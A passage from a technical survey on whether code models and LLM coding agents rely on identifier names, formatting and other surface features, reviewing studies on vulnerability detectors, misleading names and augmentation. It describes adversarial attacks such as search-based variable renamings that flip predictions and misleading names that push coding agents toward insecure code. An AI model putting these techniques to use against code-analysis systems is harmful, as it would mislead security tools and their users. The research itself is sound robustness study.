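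Wen and colleagues searched for variable renamings that change a network's answer. They compared three sources of names, six ways of ranking variables and seven search algorithms on four classification tasks and three networks (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5). The genetic algorithm was the most effective single algorithm in 7 of the 12 combinations of task and network. It used names chosen to keep the network's internal vector for the whole program close to the original. Combining it with RNNS beat ALERT by up to 22.57%. In one example, renaming the variable `count` to `nil` in a Java program changes the network's answer about which programming exercise the program solves.

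A successful attack proves that the output for that program depended on its names. It doesn't prove that the network learned a spurious correlation from its training data, because a network may give erratic outputs for a name it has rarely seen in that context. PerturbVar is better evidence of a learned correlation, since its names come from counts of the training labels. A failed attack proves very little, since a longer search might have succeeded. Success rates are comparable only between attacks with similar search budgets.

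### The confounding effect

Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Promises*, wanted a single number for a model's dependence on artifacts such as style and naming. In their causal graph, the program text X determines both the causal part of the code, C, and the artifacts, A. Both feed into the model's internal representation R, which determines its prediction Y. There is thus a backdoor path from C back to X and on through A and R to Y. Holding the artifacts fixed blocks it, so the backdoor formula gives

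P(Y|do(C)) = Σₐ P(Y|C, A = a) P(a).

Since nobody can list every possible artifact, Imgrund and colleagues approximate the sum with nine rewritten versions of the test programs: four in common formatting styles, two with random variable names and no comments, and three with heavier obfuscation. To find the weight P(a), they use a generative language model to calculate how likely each version is, averaged over its tokens, and scale the results to add up to 1. This way, versions that look more like ordinary code should count for more.

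The confounding effect c is the relative change in a performance measure M,

c = (Σₐ M(f(kₐ(x))) P(a) − M(f(x))) / M(f(x)),

where f is the model and kₐ rewrites program x in version a. For M they use balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, for which guessing gives 50%. A value of c near zero means that the rewriting makes no difference on average.

They applied this to the detectors CodeT5+, LineVul and ReVeal, all trained on Big-Vul. The first two are transformers, which read code as a sequence of tokens, and ReVeal is a graph neural network.

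| Test programs | CodeT5+ | LineVul | ReVeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.62% | 93.09% | 63.57% |
| Reformatted in four styles | 59.01–59.21% | 57.67–58.95% | 63.43–63.62% |
| Obfuscated | 53.61% | 52.11% | 50.51% |
| Combined prediction ("causal accuracy") | 59.09% | 58.71% | 64.18% |

With the last row as the weighted performance, c is −38% for CodeT5+, −37% for LineVul and +1% for ReVeal. ReVeal's combined score is higher than its score on any single version. This is possible because Imgrund and colleagues average the predictions for each program before comparing the result with the label, so errors on different versions can cancel out.

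The reformatting results can't support the conclusion that ReVeal's performance rests on causal features. ReVeal receives a graph of the parsed program, which indentation and line breaks hardly affect, so it would have passed the reformatting test whatever it had learned. When the code is obfuscated, ReVeal does no better than guessing.

In the example that Imgrund and colleagues print, however, the obfuscation turns the number 0 into `0o0`, a notation that standard C did not have in 2023. A compiler would have rejected the result, and a parser that builds graphs may mishandle it too. Some of the drop to 50.51% could therefore come from broken code rather than reliance on names.

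### Does a fault in the data explain the drop?

A fall of 35 percentage points after reformatting is suspiciously large. *StagedVulBERT* reports that the program that prepared LineVul's copy of Big-Vul removed all indentation from the vulnerable functions but left it in the harmless ones. A model can therefore detect vulnerable functions in that copy just by checking whether the lines begin with spaces. A code formatter restores the indentation, which makes the vulnerable functions look harmless to a model that does this.

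*Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability* (2024) directly tests this explanation by trimming leading and trailing spaces from every line of LineVul's data, in both classes, and retraining the detector. LineVul's F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.40, and UniXcoder's fell from 0.86 to 0.26. Removing blank lines or comments instead left both at about 0.85. Because the models were retrained on the trimmed code, an unfamiliar layout cannot explain the drop.

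These results are F1 scores, but the published precision and recall can be used to estimate balanced accuracy. On LineVul's usual test set, where 5.6% of functions are vulnerable, it is about 93% before trimming and 67% after. The first figure agrees with Imgrund and colleagues' 93.09%. By this estimate, layout accounts for 26 of the 34 points that LineVul lost in their experiment. The other 8 may have been lost because they tested LineVul on reformatted code without retraining it.

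*StagedVulBERT* also reports a test of LineVul on data that had not gone through the faulty preparation. F1 fell only from the published 91.0% to 85.68%, which doesn't fit with a fall to 40%. Perhaps some other difference in layout survived in the test data. Or ordinary indentation may itself be informative, for instance about which project a function comes from, though it would have to account for about 45 points of F1.

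Results from other experiments are closer to the lower figure. Rahman and colleagues used LineVul's training and test split of Big-Vul, and their CodeBERT scored 0.36 to 0.38. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating line-level localization ability of learning-based code vulnerability detection models*, trained LineVul and another CodeBERT-based detector on Big-Vul, with the same learning rate and number of passes over the data. LineVul scored 0.91 and the other detector 0.40. If one program keeps white space and the other discards it, that would explain the gap, but neither group investigated this.

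The faulty indentation is therefore the most likely cause of most of the drop, though this isn't proven. Imgrund and colleagues count 379,241 functions in their data, about twice as many as in LineVul's copy, so their data may not have been prepared the same way. If it was, the fall from 94.6% to 59% is strong evidence that the two transformers used a shortcut, but weak evidence that transformers in general are this sensitive to code style. Either way, LineVul's balanced accuracy on vulnerabilities from Chromium and Debian was 50%, which its score on reformatted code predicted much better than the original 93% did.

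### Average treatment effects

The confounding effect combines many changes into one figure. To study one change at a time, researchers can borrow the average treatment effect from medicine and the social sciences,

ATE = E(Y|do(T = 1)) − E(Y|do(T = 0)),

where T = 1 means that a program has received some treatment, such as the removal of its comments, and Y is a measure of the model's performance. Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023) base their method doCode on this idea in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*. They apply it to models that predict the tokens of a program. In a case study of ten such models, they found that the models were sensitive to changes in syntax.

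If researchers apply the treatment themselves and compare two versions of the same program, the versions differ only in the treatment and any side effects of the edit. If they compare programs that already differ, such as a collection with bugs and a collection without, they have to adjust for confounders like program size.

The average treatment effect can also be zero even when the model depends heavily on the feature. If a renaming raises the probability of "vulnerable" by 0.3 in half of the programs and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, the average effect on that probability is zero. The spread of the individual effects would reveal the dependence.

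### Tracing predictions to lines of code

Pintore and colleagues use attributions, the contributions of single tokens to a prediction, to check whether the right lines influenced a detector that correctly reports a vulnerability. They add up the attributions of the tokens in each line l and rescale the sums, which gives a relevance r(l) between 0 and 1. The true label g(l) is 1 for a vulnerable line and 0 for any other. Their measure, Detection Alignment, is the overlap between the two divided by their union:

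DA = Σₗ min(r(l), g(l)) / Σₗ max(r(l), g(l)).

The score is 1 if the vulnerable lines have full relevance and all other lines have none. A vulnerable function that the detector misses counts as 0.

Two of the four measures of relevance use attention, the weights with which a transformer mixes information from different tokens, taken from the first or the last layer. The other two are integrated gradients and a method that passes relevance backwards through the network. LineVul trained on Big-Vul had an F1 score of 0.91, but its alignment was only 0.09 to 0.12. CodeT5 had an F1 of 0.93 and an alignment of 0.08 to 0.12. The weaker CodeBERT detector, with an F1 of 0.40, had the same alignment range as LineVul.

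Pintore and colleagues infer that lines without a vulnerability drive most of the correct detections. That may be right, but low values on this scale are hard to interpret. In a 20-line function with one vulnerable line, a detector that gives that line a relevance of 1 and every other line 0.3 has found the flaw, yet its alignment is only 1/(1 + 19 × 0.3) = 0.15. A detector that gives every line a relevance of 1 would score the share of vulnerable lines in the function. *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction* (Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski, 2025) reports that the median share in Big-Vul's vulnerable functions is 7%. The measured values are close to what a detector would get with no localisation, which supports Pintore and colleagues' conclusion, but a good detector might not score much higher.

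The line labels used as ground truth are uncertain too. Datasets usually mark the lines that a repair changed or deleted, but many repairs only add a missing check, which leaves no line to mark. *Beyond the Diff* (2026) describes a new dataset in which this method marks no lines in 4,248 vulnerable functions, more than a quarter of the total. It marks the wrong lines in another 946, for example because the repair wrapped an old statement in a new condition and so changed its indentation. A function with no marked lines gets an alignment of zero regardless of what the detector does.

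In one Big-Vul function, the vulnerable line copies a name with `strcpy`, but CodeBERT, trained on Devign, gave more weight to a nearby `memcpy`. Pintore and colleagues suspect a spurious correlation, because 766 of the vulnerable functions in Devign contain `memcpy` and only 36 contain `strcpy`. These counts don't establish that `memcpy` predicts the label, because they don't include how often it occurs in harmless functions.

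### Why attribution doesn't prove use

Attribution can give a token credit even if the prediction would have been the same without it. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of 1 and a + b, where a and b are cues that equal 1 if present and 0 if absent. When both are present, integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each, but removing just one leaves the output at 1. Attribution also works at the level of tokens or lines, so it can't distinguish between good and bad reasons for relying on the right part of the code. For example, a vulnerability detector may rely on the vulnerable line because of a variable name in it.

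Attention weights are a particularly weak guide to whether a model is using a shortcut. Imgrund and colleagues trained three versions of CodeT5+, one on the original code, one on uniformly formatted code and one on code split into tokens without any layout. Without further changes to the test code, their balanced accuracies were 94.62%, 83.15% and 59.51%. Although the models had learned to make very different predictions, the line with the most attention was vulnerable in 38.67% of the functions for all three, compared with 26.86% for a random order.

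Al Debeyan and colleagues used integrated gradients to look for biases in LineVul on Big-Vul. Their result shows how attribution can lead researchers to the smaller problem. Only 62% of the vulnerable lines received a positive total attribution, and in 39% of the correctly detected functions, at least one comment line contributed to the prediction. They concluded that comments were a source of bias and removed them. They also added repaired functions as harmless examples and dropped vulnerable functions whose repair had changed only comments. The F1 score rose from 0.92 to 0.96.

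They don't mention indentation, but in the retraining experiment on the same detector and dataset, trimming the spaces lowered F1 from 0.90 to 0.40, while removing comments lowered it only to 0.86. A ranking of lines cannot single out indentation because it is spread over almost every line of a function.

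## Do large language models still depend on names and surface form?

Most of the detectors described so far have roughly 125 million parameters and were trained on a single dataset. Large language models have billions of parameters and far more code in their training data, and they usually answer from a prompt alone. They have less opportunity to pick up the peculiarities of Devign or Big-Vul, but they have learned a great deal about what names usually mean.

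A model can reasonably use a name as evidence, but it should not follow the name when the code contradicts it. Rahman and colleagues' comparison of random and opposite-class names also applies to large models. If a model performs worse when neutral placeholders such as `var1` replace the original names, it was using those names. If it performs even worse with misleading names, it is following names against the code.

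None of the models named below is among the strongest of late 2026. The newest, such as Claude Opus 4.6, were already available in March 2026, and many of the others date from 2023 to 2025.

### What models lose without names

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all well behind the best current models. They replaced the identifiers in Python programs with placeholders, strings of look-alike characters, terms from unrelated fields such as medicine, or misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up.

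In one experiment, the models summarised code from two benchmarks. ClassEval consists of classes with descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench consists of solutions to programming contests. GPT-4o graded the summaries from 0 to 100 against reference descriptions.

| Model | ClassEval, original | ClassEval, renamed | LiveCodeBench, original | LiveCodeBench, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
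| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

GPT-4o recognised one ClassEval program as the game Minesweeper when the code had its original names. After the renaming, it described line by line how the code updates a grid and never mentioned a game. A programmer might do no better with the renamed code, because the names carried most of the information about the program's purpose. The performance drops on ClassEval are therefore mostly due to this missing information. Renaming removes little information from contest solutions, since their variable names have a median length of about two characters and the algorithm itself often reveals the purpose.

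Predicting a program's output is a stricter test, because the output doesn't depend on the names. Le and colleagues used 37 ClassEval programs and 96 LiveCodeBench programs with complicated control flow. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the four models.

| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Placeholders | 81.4 | 83.5 |
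| Look-alike characters | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| Terms from unrelated fields | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Misleading | 81.1 | 87.2 |

Every kind of renaming lowered the average score, but the look-alike strings, which make variables hard for anyone to tell apart, did the most damage. On LiveCodeBench, they lowered Llama 4 Maverick's score from 80.2% to 56.4%. Misleading names should have done more damage if the models were following the meanings of names, so the pattern doesn't suggest that they were. The smaller differences on ClassEval mean little, since a single program there is worth 2.7 points.

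Placeholder names are easy to tell apart, but they still lower scores on LiveCodeBench by about seven points. Memorisation may explain some of the drop. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs, chosen so that the correct outputs differed from those in the published benchmark, and counted how often a model answered with the old output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so for 13 programs with their original names, 5 with look-alike names and 2 with misleading names. The counts for Llama 4 Maverick were 9, 5 and 3, and DeepSeek V3 never did it. In these cases, the familiar names seem to have triggered recall of the old answer, regardless of what the names meant.

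### When names contradict the code

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, tested more directly whether models follow misleading names. They put the identifiers from one function into an unrelated one. A model then had to choose between a description of the function it was shown and a description of the function that supplied the names. The four models they tested are much older and weaker than today's best.

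| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Names from the other function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Placeholders hardly reduced the accuracy of the last three models, so the code alone was enough for them to choose correctly. With the borrowed names, they chose the wrong description in 21% to 27% of cases. Missing information can't explain these errors, because the placeholder versions contained no more information about the program than the versions with borrowed names.

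Code completion gives weaker evidence because the models in these tests received only a function's header and first lines, with no description of the task, so the name was part of the specification. GPT-4o-mini solved 88.2% of short Python tasks with the original names, 83.9% with placeholders and 73.2% with borrowed names. In one example, Shen and colleagues renamed an unfinished function for the mean absolute deviation to `even_odd_count`, and GPT-3.5 completed it with code that counts even and odd numbers, as a programmer might have done too.

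Misleading names had hardly any effect on type inference when nearby code made the type clear. Shen and colleagues selected 317 variables whose types followed from the surrounding statements, then changed only that variable's name in each case. The accuracy of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 points. CodeBERT, by contrast, relied heavily on names when Li and colleagues trained it to infer types. The comparison with the description task is not quite fair, because one misleading name is easier to ignore than a whole function full of them.

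Shen and colleagues also tried a prompt saying that the names might have been altered and asking for placeholders to be substituted before the code was summarised. This and similar prompts recovered part of the loss for some models but never all of it.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they could follow a program statement by statement and ignore its names. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) asked small reasoning models to predict the outputs of 20 short functions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right in 63.8% of attempts with the original names, 64.2% with uninformative ones and 51.8% with misleading ones. SmolLM3-3B scored 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. Misleading names lowered both models' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while uninformative names changed it by at most one.

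That is the reverse of the LiveCodeBench result, where misleading names did less harm than placeholders. The larger models in that experiment may have been better at ignoring names, or the misleading names may have been less persuasive. The two reasoning models have three and seven billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of late 2026, so their results show only that step-by-step reasoning is not enough protection by itself.

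Fifty computer science students had attempted the same functions in an earlier study. Their accuracy fell only slightly, from 40.5% with the original names to 38.0% with misleading ones. The most experienced group's accuracy appeared to rise, from 40.5% to 55.6%, but these percentages are consistent with 17 correct answers out of 42 and 15 out of 27, which are too few answers to establish an improvement.

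### Wrong names beside correct comments

A stronger model may work out what a program does and still write the wrong name. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, reports 192 runs on two JavaScript programs, 183 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 9 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.6 is much closer to today's best models than any of the models discussed above, though Anthropic has since released stronger ones.

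Guzmán Lorenzo gave wrong names to some of the variables in two programs, one that simulates forces between the points of a graph and one that searches for the shortest path. For example, a variable for a repulsive force was named `attraction`. An obfuscator then scrambled the order of execution and moved the names into an encoded table, and the prompt asked the model to turn the result back into readable code. At least one wrong name reappeared in each of the 13 baseline runs, eight on the simulation and five on the path search.

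In 15 of 17 runs on the simulation, the model also described the operation correctly, for instance in a comment about repulsion beside the variable `attraction`, so it had evidently identified what the code did. Asking it to check every name against the mathematics never had an effect. Asking for a fresh implementation did make a difference, leaving wrong names in one of five runs on the simulation and none of five on the path search.

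Whether this is an error depends on the purpose of the task. Deobfuscation usually means recovering the original program, which contained the wrong names, so keeping them may be correct. When the code was readable from the start, Opus 4.6 corrected the wrong names in every test, although Guzmán Lorenzo ran each test only once. The result is better evidence that the wording of a task affects which names a model writes than that the model misreads the program. The study also used only two programs, and the person who chose the wrong names scored the comments.

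### Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning

Prompts for new code often include a function name and examples as well as an instruction. In *CodeSCM*, Gupta, Bhatt and Jana (2025) measured how much each part matters to GPT-4 Turbo, WizardCoder-15B and Llama-3-8B, models from 2023 and 2024 that current ones far surpass. To measure a part's total effect on the share of tasks solved, they removed it from the prompt. To measure its direct effect, they changed its form but kept its meaning, for instance by adding a meaningless prefix to the function's name. Their causal graph separates effects that pass through the prompt's meaning from direct effects that bypass it, and they regard the direct effects as spurious.

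Replacing the function's name with a standard one lowered GPT-4 Turbo's share of solved tasks by 18.9 percentage points on HumanEval+ and 42.9 on mMBPP+, two sets of short Python tasks. The name's direct effects were only 1.8 and 2.8 points, so GPT-4 Turbo was using the information in the name and was not very sensitive to its exact form. The 42.9-point drop may exaggerate how informative the names were, since some programs may have crashed because their function names no longer matched those in the tests. Crashes rose by 32 points as a share of failures, while wrong results fell by 31.

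Other changes of form had larger effects. Gupta and colleagues replaced the equality in each example with two inequalities, so that "the result is 2" became "the result is at least 2 and at most 2". This lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score on mMBPP+ by 6.3 points and WizardCoder's score on HumanEval+ by 12.2 points. Inserting code that never runs lowered WizardCoder's score on HumanEval+ by 9.8 points.

The same kind of dead code raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on 55 Java functions from 43.6% to 61.8% (from 24 functions to 34). Without it, the model sometimes wrapped its answer in a class it had invented. The dead code made this less common, so it helped with the format of the answer and not with the algorithm.

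This case makes it harder to interpret direct effects as spurious correlations, because a change of form can also clarify what kind of answer the prompt requires. Gupta and colleagues average the absolute values of the effects, which gives GPT-4 Turbo a mean direct effect of 5.9 points for the code part of the prompt. More than three quarters of that figure comes from the improvement on the Java functions.

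### Agents that can run the code

A coding agent is a language model that can search files, edit them and run commands. Running a program gives it evidence that doesn't depend on names. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. An agent solves a problem if its repair to the project's code passes a set of tests. The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which are newer than most of those above but weaker than the best models of late 2026.

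One system changes the names an agent sees in a project and restores the originals in the agent's commands before they reach the real project. For example, the agent may see `LedgerSuite` wherever the project has `QuerySet`. The system also rewords the problem description, reorders functions within files and rewrites the code near the fault without changing its behaviour. With all four changes, the share of problems solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Of the individual changes, renaming caused the largest drop.

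Memorization is again a likely reason. Before the agents had access to any files, Chen and colleagues gave each model the problem's identifier and parts of its description. For more than 65% of the problems, every model produced specific details that were not in the prompt, such as the names of the affected files. When the researchers applied the changes to problems that appeared after the models' release, the agents did more work, but the share of problems they solved did not fall. The agents could evidently cope with unfamiliar names when they had no solution to remember.

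A smaller test suggests the same conclusion. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes an agent that examines software for security flaws, and checks its robustness on 20 tasks by renaming identifiers, deleting comments and moving files. Over 60 runs, the success rate fell from 71.7% to 68.3%, a difference of two runs.

Success rates alone can't show whether an agent relied on memory, so *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) classifies how an agent writes each renamed symbol of a library: with the new name, the old name, both, or a made-up one. The old name suggests that the agent relied on memory, whereas a made-up name is a different kind of failure. Programs with either error often fail to run and so receive the same score.

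None of these tests used deliberately misleading names, but *NameTrap* (2026) did. Its six coding agents produced insecure results in 31.1% of cases on average with misleading names, compared with 11.8% with random names and 6.6% with neutral ones. Running code protects against a misleading name only if some test exposes the problem, and insecure code can pass every ordinary test.

### What fine-tuning brings back

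A large model fine-tuned on a vulnerability dataset can learn shortcuts, as the smaller detectors could. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, fine-tuned five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Each had seven or eight billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than today's leading models. They built two datasets with the same vulnerable C and C++ functions. The harmless examples were unrelated functions in one dataset and repaired versions of the vulnerable functions in the other.

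After training on the dataset with unrelated functions, the models flagged 80% to 85% of the vulnerable functions in its test set and 22% to 30% of the harmless ones. But on the test set with repaired versions, they flagged 97% to 98% of the vulnerable functions and 94% to 95% of the repaired ones. Flagging every function there would have given about the same F1 score. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned what kind of function tends to have vulnerabilities but could not recognise the flaw itself.

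But the 94% may be too high for new code. Both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, so a model should find about the same share of them in either test, but the share rose from at most 85% in the first test to at least 97% in the second. Huang and colleagues may have split the two datasets into training and test data separately, which could explain the rise. Many of the functions in the second test would then have been in the training data for the first, and a model that had memorised them would probably also flag a repaired version that differs by a line or two.

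This problem doesn't affect the results for models trained on the repaired versions, because the researchers kept each pair together when they split that dataset. These models did little better, with a balanced accuracy on new pairs, calculated from the published rates, of 53% to 56%, just above the 50% expected from guessing. Bian and colleagues' smaller networks had similar trouble with pairs. The task itself may be part of the difficulty, since Risse and colleagues found that judging a function usually requires code from outside it.

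Huang and colleagues also trained the models to explain their answers step by step, using sample explanations that GPT-5.4 wrote after being given the correct label. For models trained on the unrelated functions, the share of repaired functions flagged as vulnerable fell from about 94% to between 40% and 65%. But the share of vulnerable functions they found also fell, to between 46% and 69%. Their balanced accuracy on the pairs rose only from 51–52% to 52–53%, so the explanations made the models report fewer vulnerabilities without making them much better at telling a flaw from its repair.

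Training with explanations made the predictions more stable. When Huang and colleagues randomly renamed functions and parameters and inserted comments, white space and dead code, F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for models trained without explanations and by at most about 1.1 points for those trained with them. Other researchers have tried to make predictions stable by fine-tuning on adversarial rewrites or by steering the model's attention.

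Fine-tuning can also remove robustness that the original model had. Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, compared Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model specialised for security work, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model built on the same base model. Both are small and belong to an older generation. The task was to decide whether a script was malicious. The specialised model did better on scripts in their usual form, but it missed some malicious scripts that had been rewritten without changing their behaviour. The general model missed none of these.

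To find the cause, Fetterman altered the specialised model's internal computations on 293 pairs of malicious and harmless scripts that shared suspicious features. Replacing the signals from four attention heads removed about 81% of the average margin in favour of "malicious". The general model already had this pathway, but fine-tuning had strengthened the links between certain words and the verdict, which helped as long as those words appeared in their usual form.

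One would expect a shortcut to arise this way, but a simpler explanation for the general model's perfect record may be that it labels any script malicious more readily, and so misses fewer rewritten ones. In an earlier evaluation, the specialised model had 16% higher precision, so the general model apparently raises more false alarms.

### Accuracy is a poor guide to robustness

If better models relied less on surface form, accuracy on ordinary code would predict robustness. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SoK*, a review of security research on AI for code, using C and C++ functions from Big-Vul. They prompted six large language models: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Scout. Several of these were leading models in 2025, but newer ones have overtaken them all. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned UniXcoder on Big-Vul.

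On the unaltered functions, UniXcoder had an F1 score of about 0.85, while the large models scored between 0.61 and 0.66. Wu and colleagues then applied adversarial rewrites, including misleading names. GPT-4o's accuracy changed by about 4.4% on average and UniXcoder's by 6.1%, compared with 18.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 19.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Renaming affected every model's answers, usually in the direction the researchers intended. Reasoning before answering did not guarantee robustness, since Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons first and GPT-4o does not.

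Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness have little correlation. Seven models are too few to measure a correlation well, especially when six of them have nearly the same accuracy, but the results do show that one can't be used as a substitute for the other. UniXcoder was both highly accurate and relatively robust, but its F1 score on LineVul's copy of Big-Vul depended heavily on indentation. If the data that Wu and colleagues used has the same fault, UniXcoder may have withstood the renaming partly because it relied on indentation rather than names.

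## How far do augmentation, normalisation and adversarial training get?

If a model changes its answer when someone renames a variable or adds a comment, the obvious remedies are to train it on code with such changes or to undo them before the code reaches the model. Neither approach needs a causal graph, so they are the baselines a causal method has to beat.

### Why random renaming is already an intervention

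Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training programs, each with its original's label. When the transformation sets a feature at random, it also breaks the link between that feature and the label. In the invented example with projects A and B, 55% of the functions with `ctx` were vulnerable, compared with 15% of those without it. Suppose a coin toss now decides whether each of the 2,000 functions uses `ctx`. On average, 500 functions from each project get the name, and 300 + 50 = 350 of these 1,000 are vulnerable. The rate is then 35% both with and without the name.

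This is the randomised trial that the backdoor formula is meant to imitate, and it gives the same answer. Unlike the formula, it doesn't require anyone to record which project a function came from, or even to suspect that the project matters. The coin toss also creates combinations that real data often lack, such as a name from project A in the code of project B. Imgrund and colleagues apply the same reasoning to test programs when they say that rewriting code "should resemble a causal intervention".

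The calculation assumes, however, that the randomised names replace the original ones. If the training set instead keeps the originals and adds one randomised copy of each function, 45% of the functions with `ctx` are vulnerable and 25% of those without, so the shortcut is weaker but still useful. With nine copies per original, the rates are 37% and 33%. Using random strings as the new names is worse still, because `ctx` then never appears in the copies. Its rate stays at 55%, and a model can learn to ignore random-looking names and still rely on `ctx`.

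### When training and test transformations differ

Randomisation covers only the features that someone thought to transform. Risse and Böhme therefore tested whether training on one transformation protects a detector against another. They wrote ten transformations for C functions. Some rename the function, rename or reorder its parameters, or move its body into a separate function. Others add white space, comments, code that never runs or a call to a new, empty function, and one removes all comments. An eleventh transformation picks one of the ten at random for each function.

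They applied these to six transformers pretrained on code: UniXcoder, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CoTexT, VulBERTa and PLBart. The datasets were Devign and VulDeePecker. VulDeePecker contains 61,600 C and C++ samples, of which about 17,700 are vulnerable, mainly because of buffer and resource-management errors. On unaltered code, the six models averaged 65.7% accuracy on Devign and an F1 score of 0.87 on VulDeePecker. The table shows how far these averages fell on transformed test code.

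| Training code | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.5 points | −0.043 |
| Same transformation as the test code | −0.7 points | −0.008 |
| A different transformation | −3.2 points | −0.059 |

Averaged over the models, training on the matching transformation recovered 69.0% of the lost performance on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Training on a different transformation made the performance drop 30.2% larger on Devign and 77.5% larger on VulDeePecker. The 77.5% figure exaggerates the effect because it averages ratios, and CoTexT's drop more than tripled from just 0.006. For GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa, training on a different transformation made the drop on VulDeePecker slightly smaller.

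Risse and Böhme conclude that the models overfit to whatever the training transformation introduced. Their procedure makes this likely because it transforms every training function and keeps no originals. If every training function contains an inserted comment, a test function with reordered parameters is unfamiliar both because of the parameter order and because it lacks the comment. The model also never sees the same function in two forms, as it would with ordinary augmentation.

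Another of their experiments, closer to ordinary augmentation, applied a random transformation to each training function, chosen from a set that excluded the one used in the test. This recovered part of the lost performance on Devign, though less than training on the test transformation itself did. Several of the ten transformations resemble one another, so a model had often trained on one similar to the one left out. The experiment therefore shows that variety in training helps, but it doesn't show how much it helps against a kind of change unlike any in training.

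Of the individual transformations, renaming parameters or functions, removing comments and adding white space each lowered accuracy by about one point or less. Reordering the parameters lowered it by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the model, and adding an extra function lowered it by 1.8 to 18.1. The small effect of renaming fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that random names do little damage. Risse and Böhme point out that Rahman and colleagues did not test their causal method on transformations it had not trained on, so the same doubt applies to that method.

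Other reports on augmentation are mixed. *Learning Generalizable Multimodal Representations for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) summarises earlier studies that used refactoring to produce training data and describes the gains as limited and inconsistent. *SemRep* (2026) found that a model trained explicitly on semantics-preserving transformations was less susceptible to altered code than its baseline.

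### Can the models recognise a repair?

A detector that ignores every irrelevant change can still miss relevant ones. To test this, Risse and Böhme paired each of the about 13,100 vulnerable functions in Devign with its repaired version, taken from the project's history. Models trained on the ordinary Devign data averaged 43.4% accuracy on these pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The six models behind this average fall into two groups. CoTexT, VulBERTa and PLBart scored between 50% and 53%, which agrees with the results of Bian and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues on other pairs. UniXcoder, GraphCodeBERT and CodeBERT scored 41.4%, 34.2% and 29.4%. Reversing all of CodeBERT's answers would give 70.6%, but the best of the six models reached only 61.6% when trained directly on such pairs. CodeBERT is unlikely to have separated repairs from flaws better by accident than any model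 did by training, so something other than the repairs probably influenced the low scores. It is safer to conclude that the models could not recognise a repair than that they were worse than guessing.

Training on the pairs raised the average to 59.8%. On the ordinary Devign test set, the same models averaged 55.9%, barely above the 54.1% from always answering "not vulnerable".

Wrong labels limit how well any model can tell vulnerable functions from their repaired versions, because if the original was never vulnerable, the repair removed no vulnerability. Risse and Böhme examined 100 functions labelled vulnerable, confirmed 68, rejected 23 and could not decide on 9. In two other reviews of Devign, reviewers confirmed only 24% and 47% of such labels, so even experts disagree widely about which pairs contain a vulnerability.

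### Converting all code to one form

Normalisation rewrites every program in a standard form, both for training and for prediction. The shortcut feature then has the same value in every program, so the model can't learn anything from it. This is a stronger guarantee than augmentation offers, but it holds only if the rewriting completely removes the feature and users also normalise programs before prediction.

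Imgrund and colleagues normalised layout by either putting all the training functions into one formatting style or splitting them into tokens separated by single spaces, without line breaks or indentation. They left the names unchanged to measure their effect. The table gives LineVul's balanced accuracy on Big-Vul. The last column combines the predictions for the nine rewritten versions they used to measure the confounding effect.

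| Training code | Original test code | Reformatted | Obfuscated | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 57.7–59.0% | 52.1% | 58.7% |
| One formatting style | 83.6% | 67.6–68.7% | 57.3% | 67.5% |
| Tokens without layout | 65.2% | 65.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% |

Training on uniformly formatted code lowered LineVul's score by 9.5 points on the original test programs and raised it by almost as much across the rewritten ones. Anyone using this detector as intended would format new code first, so they should expect the roughly 68% it scored on formatted code rather than the 83.6%. The 68% is close to the 67% estimated earlier for LineVul after retraining on code without leading spaces.

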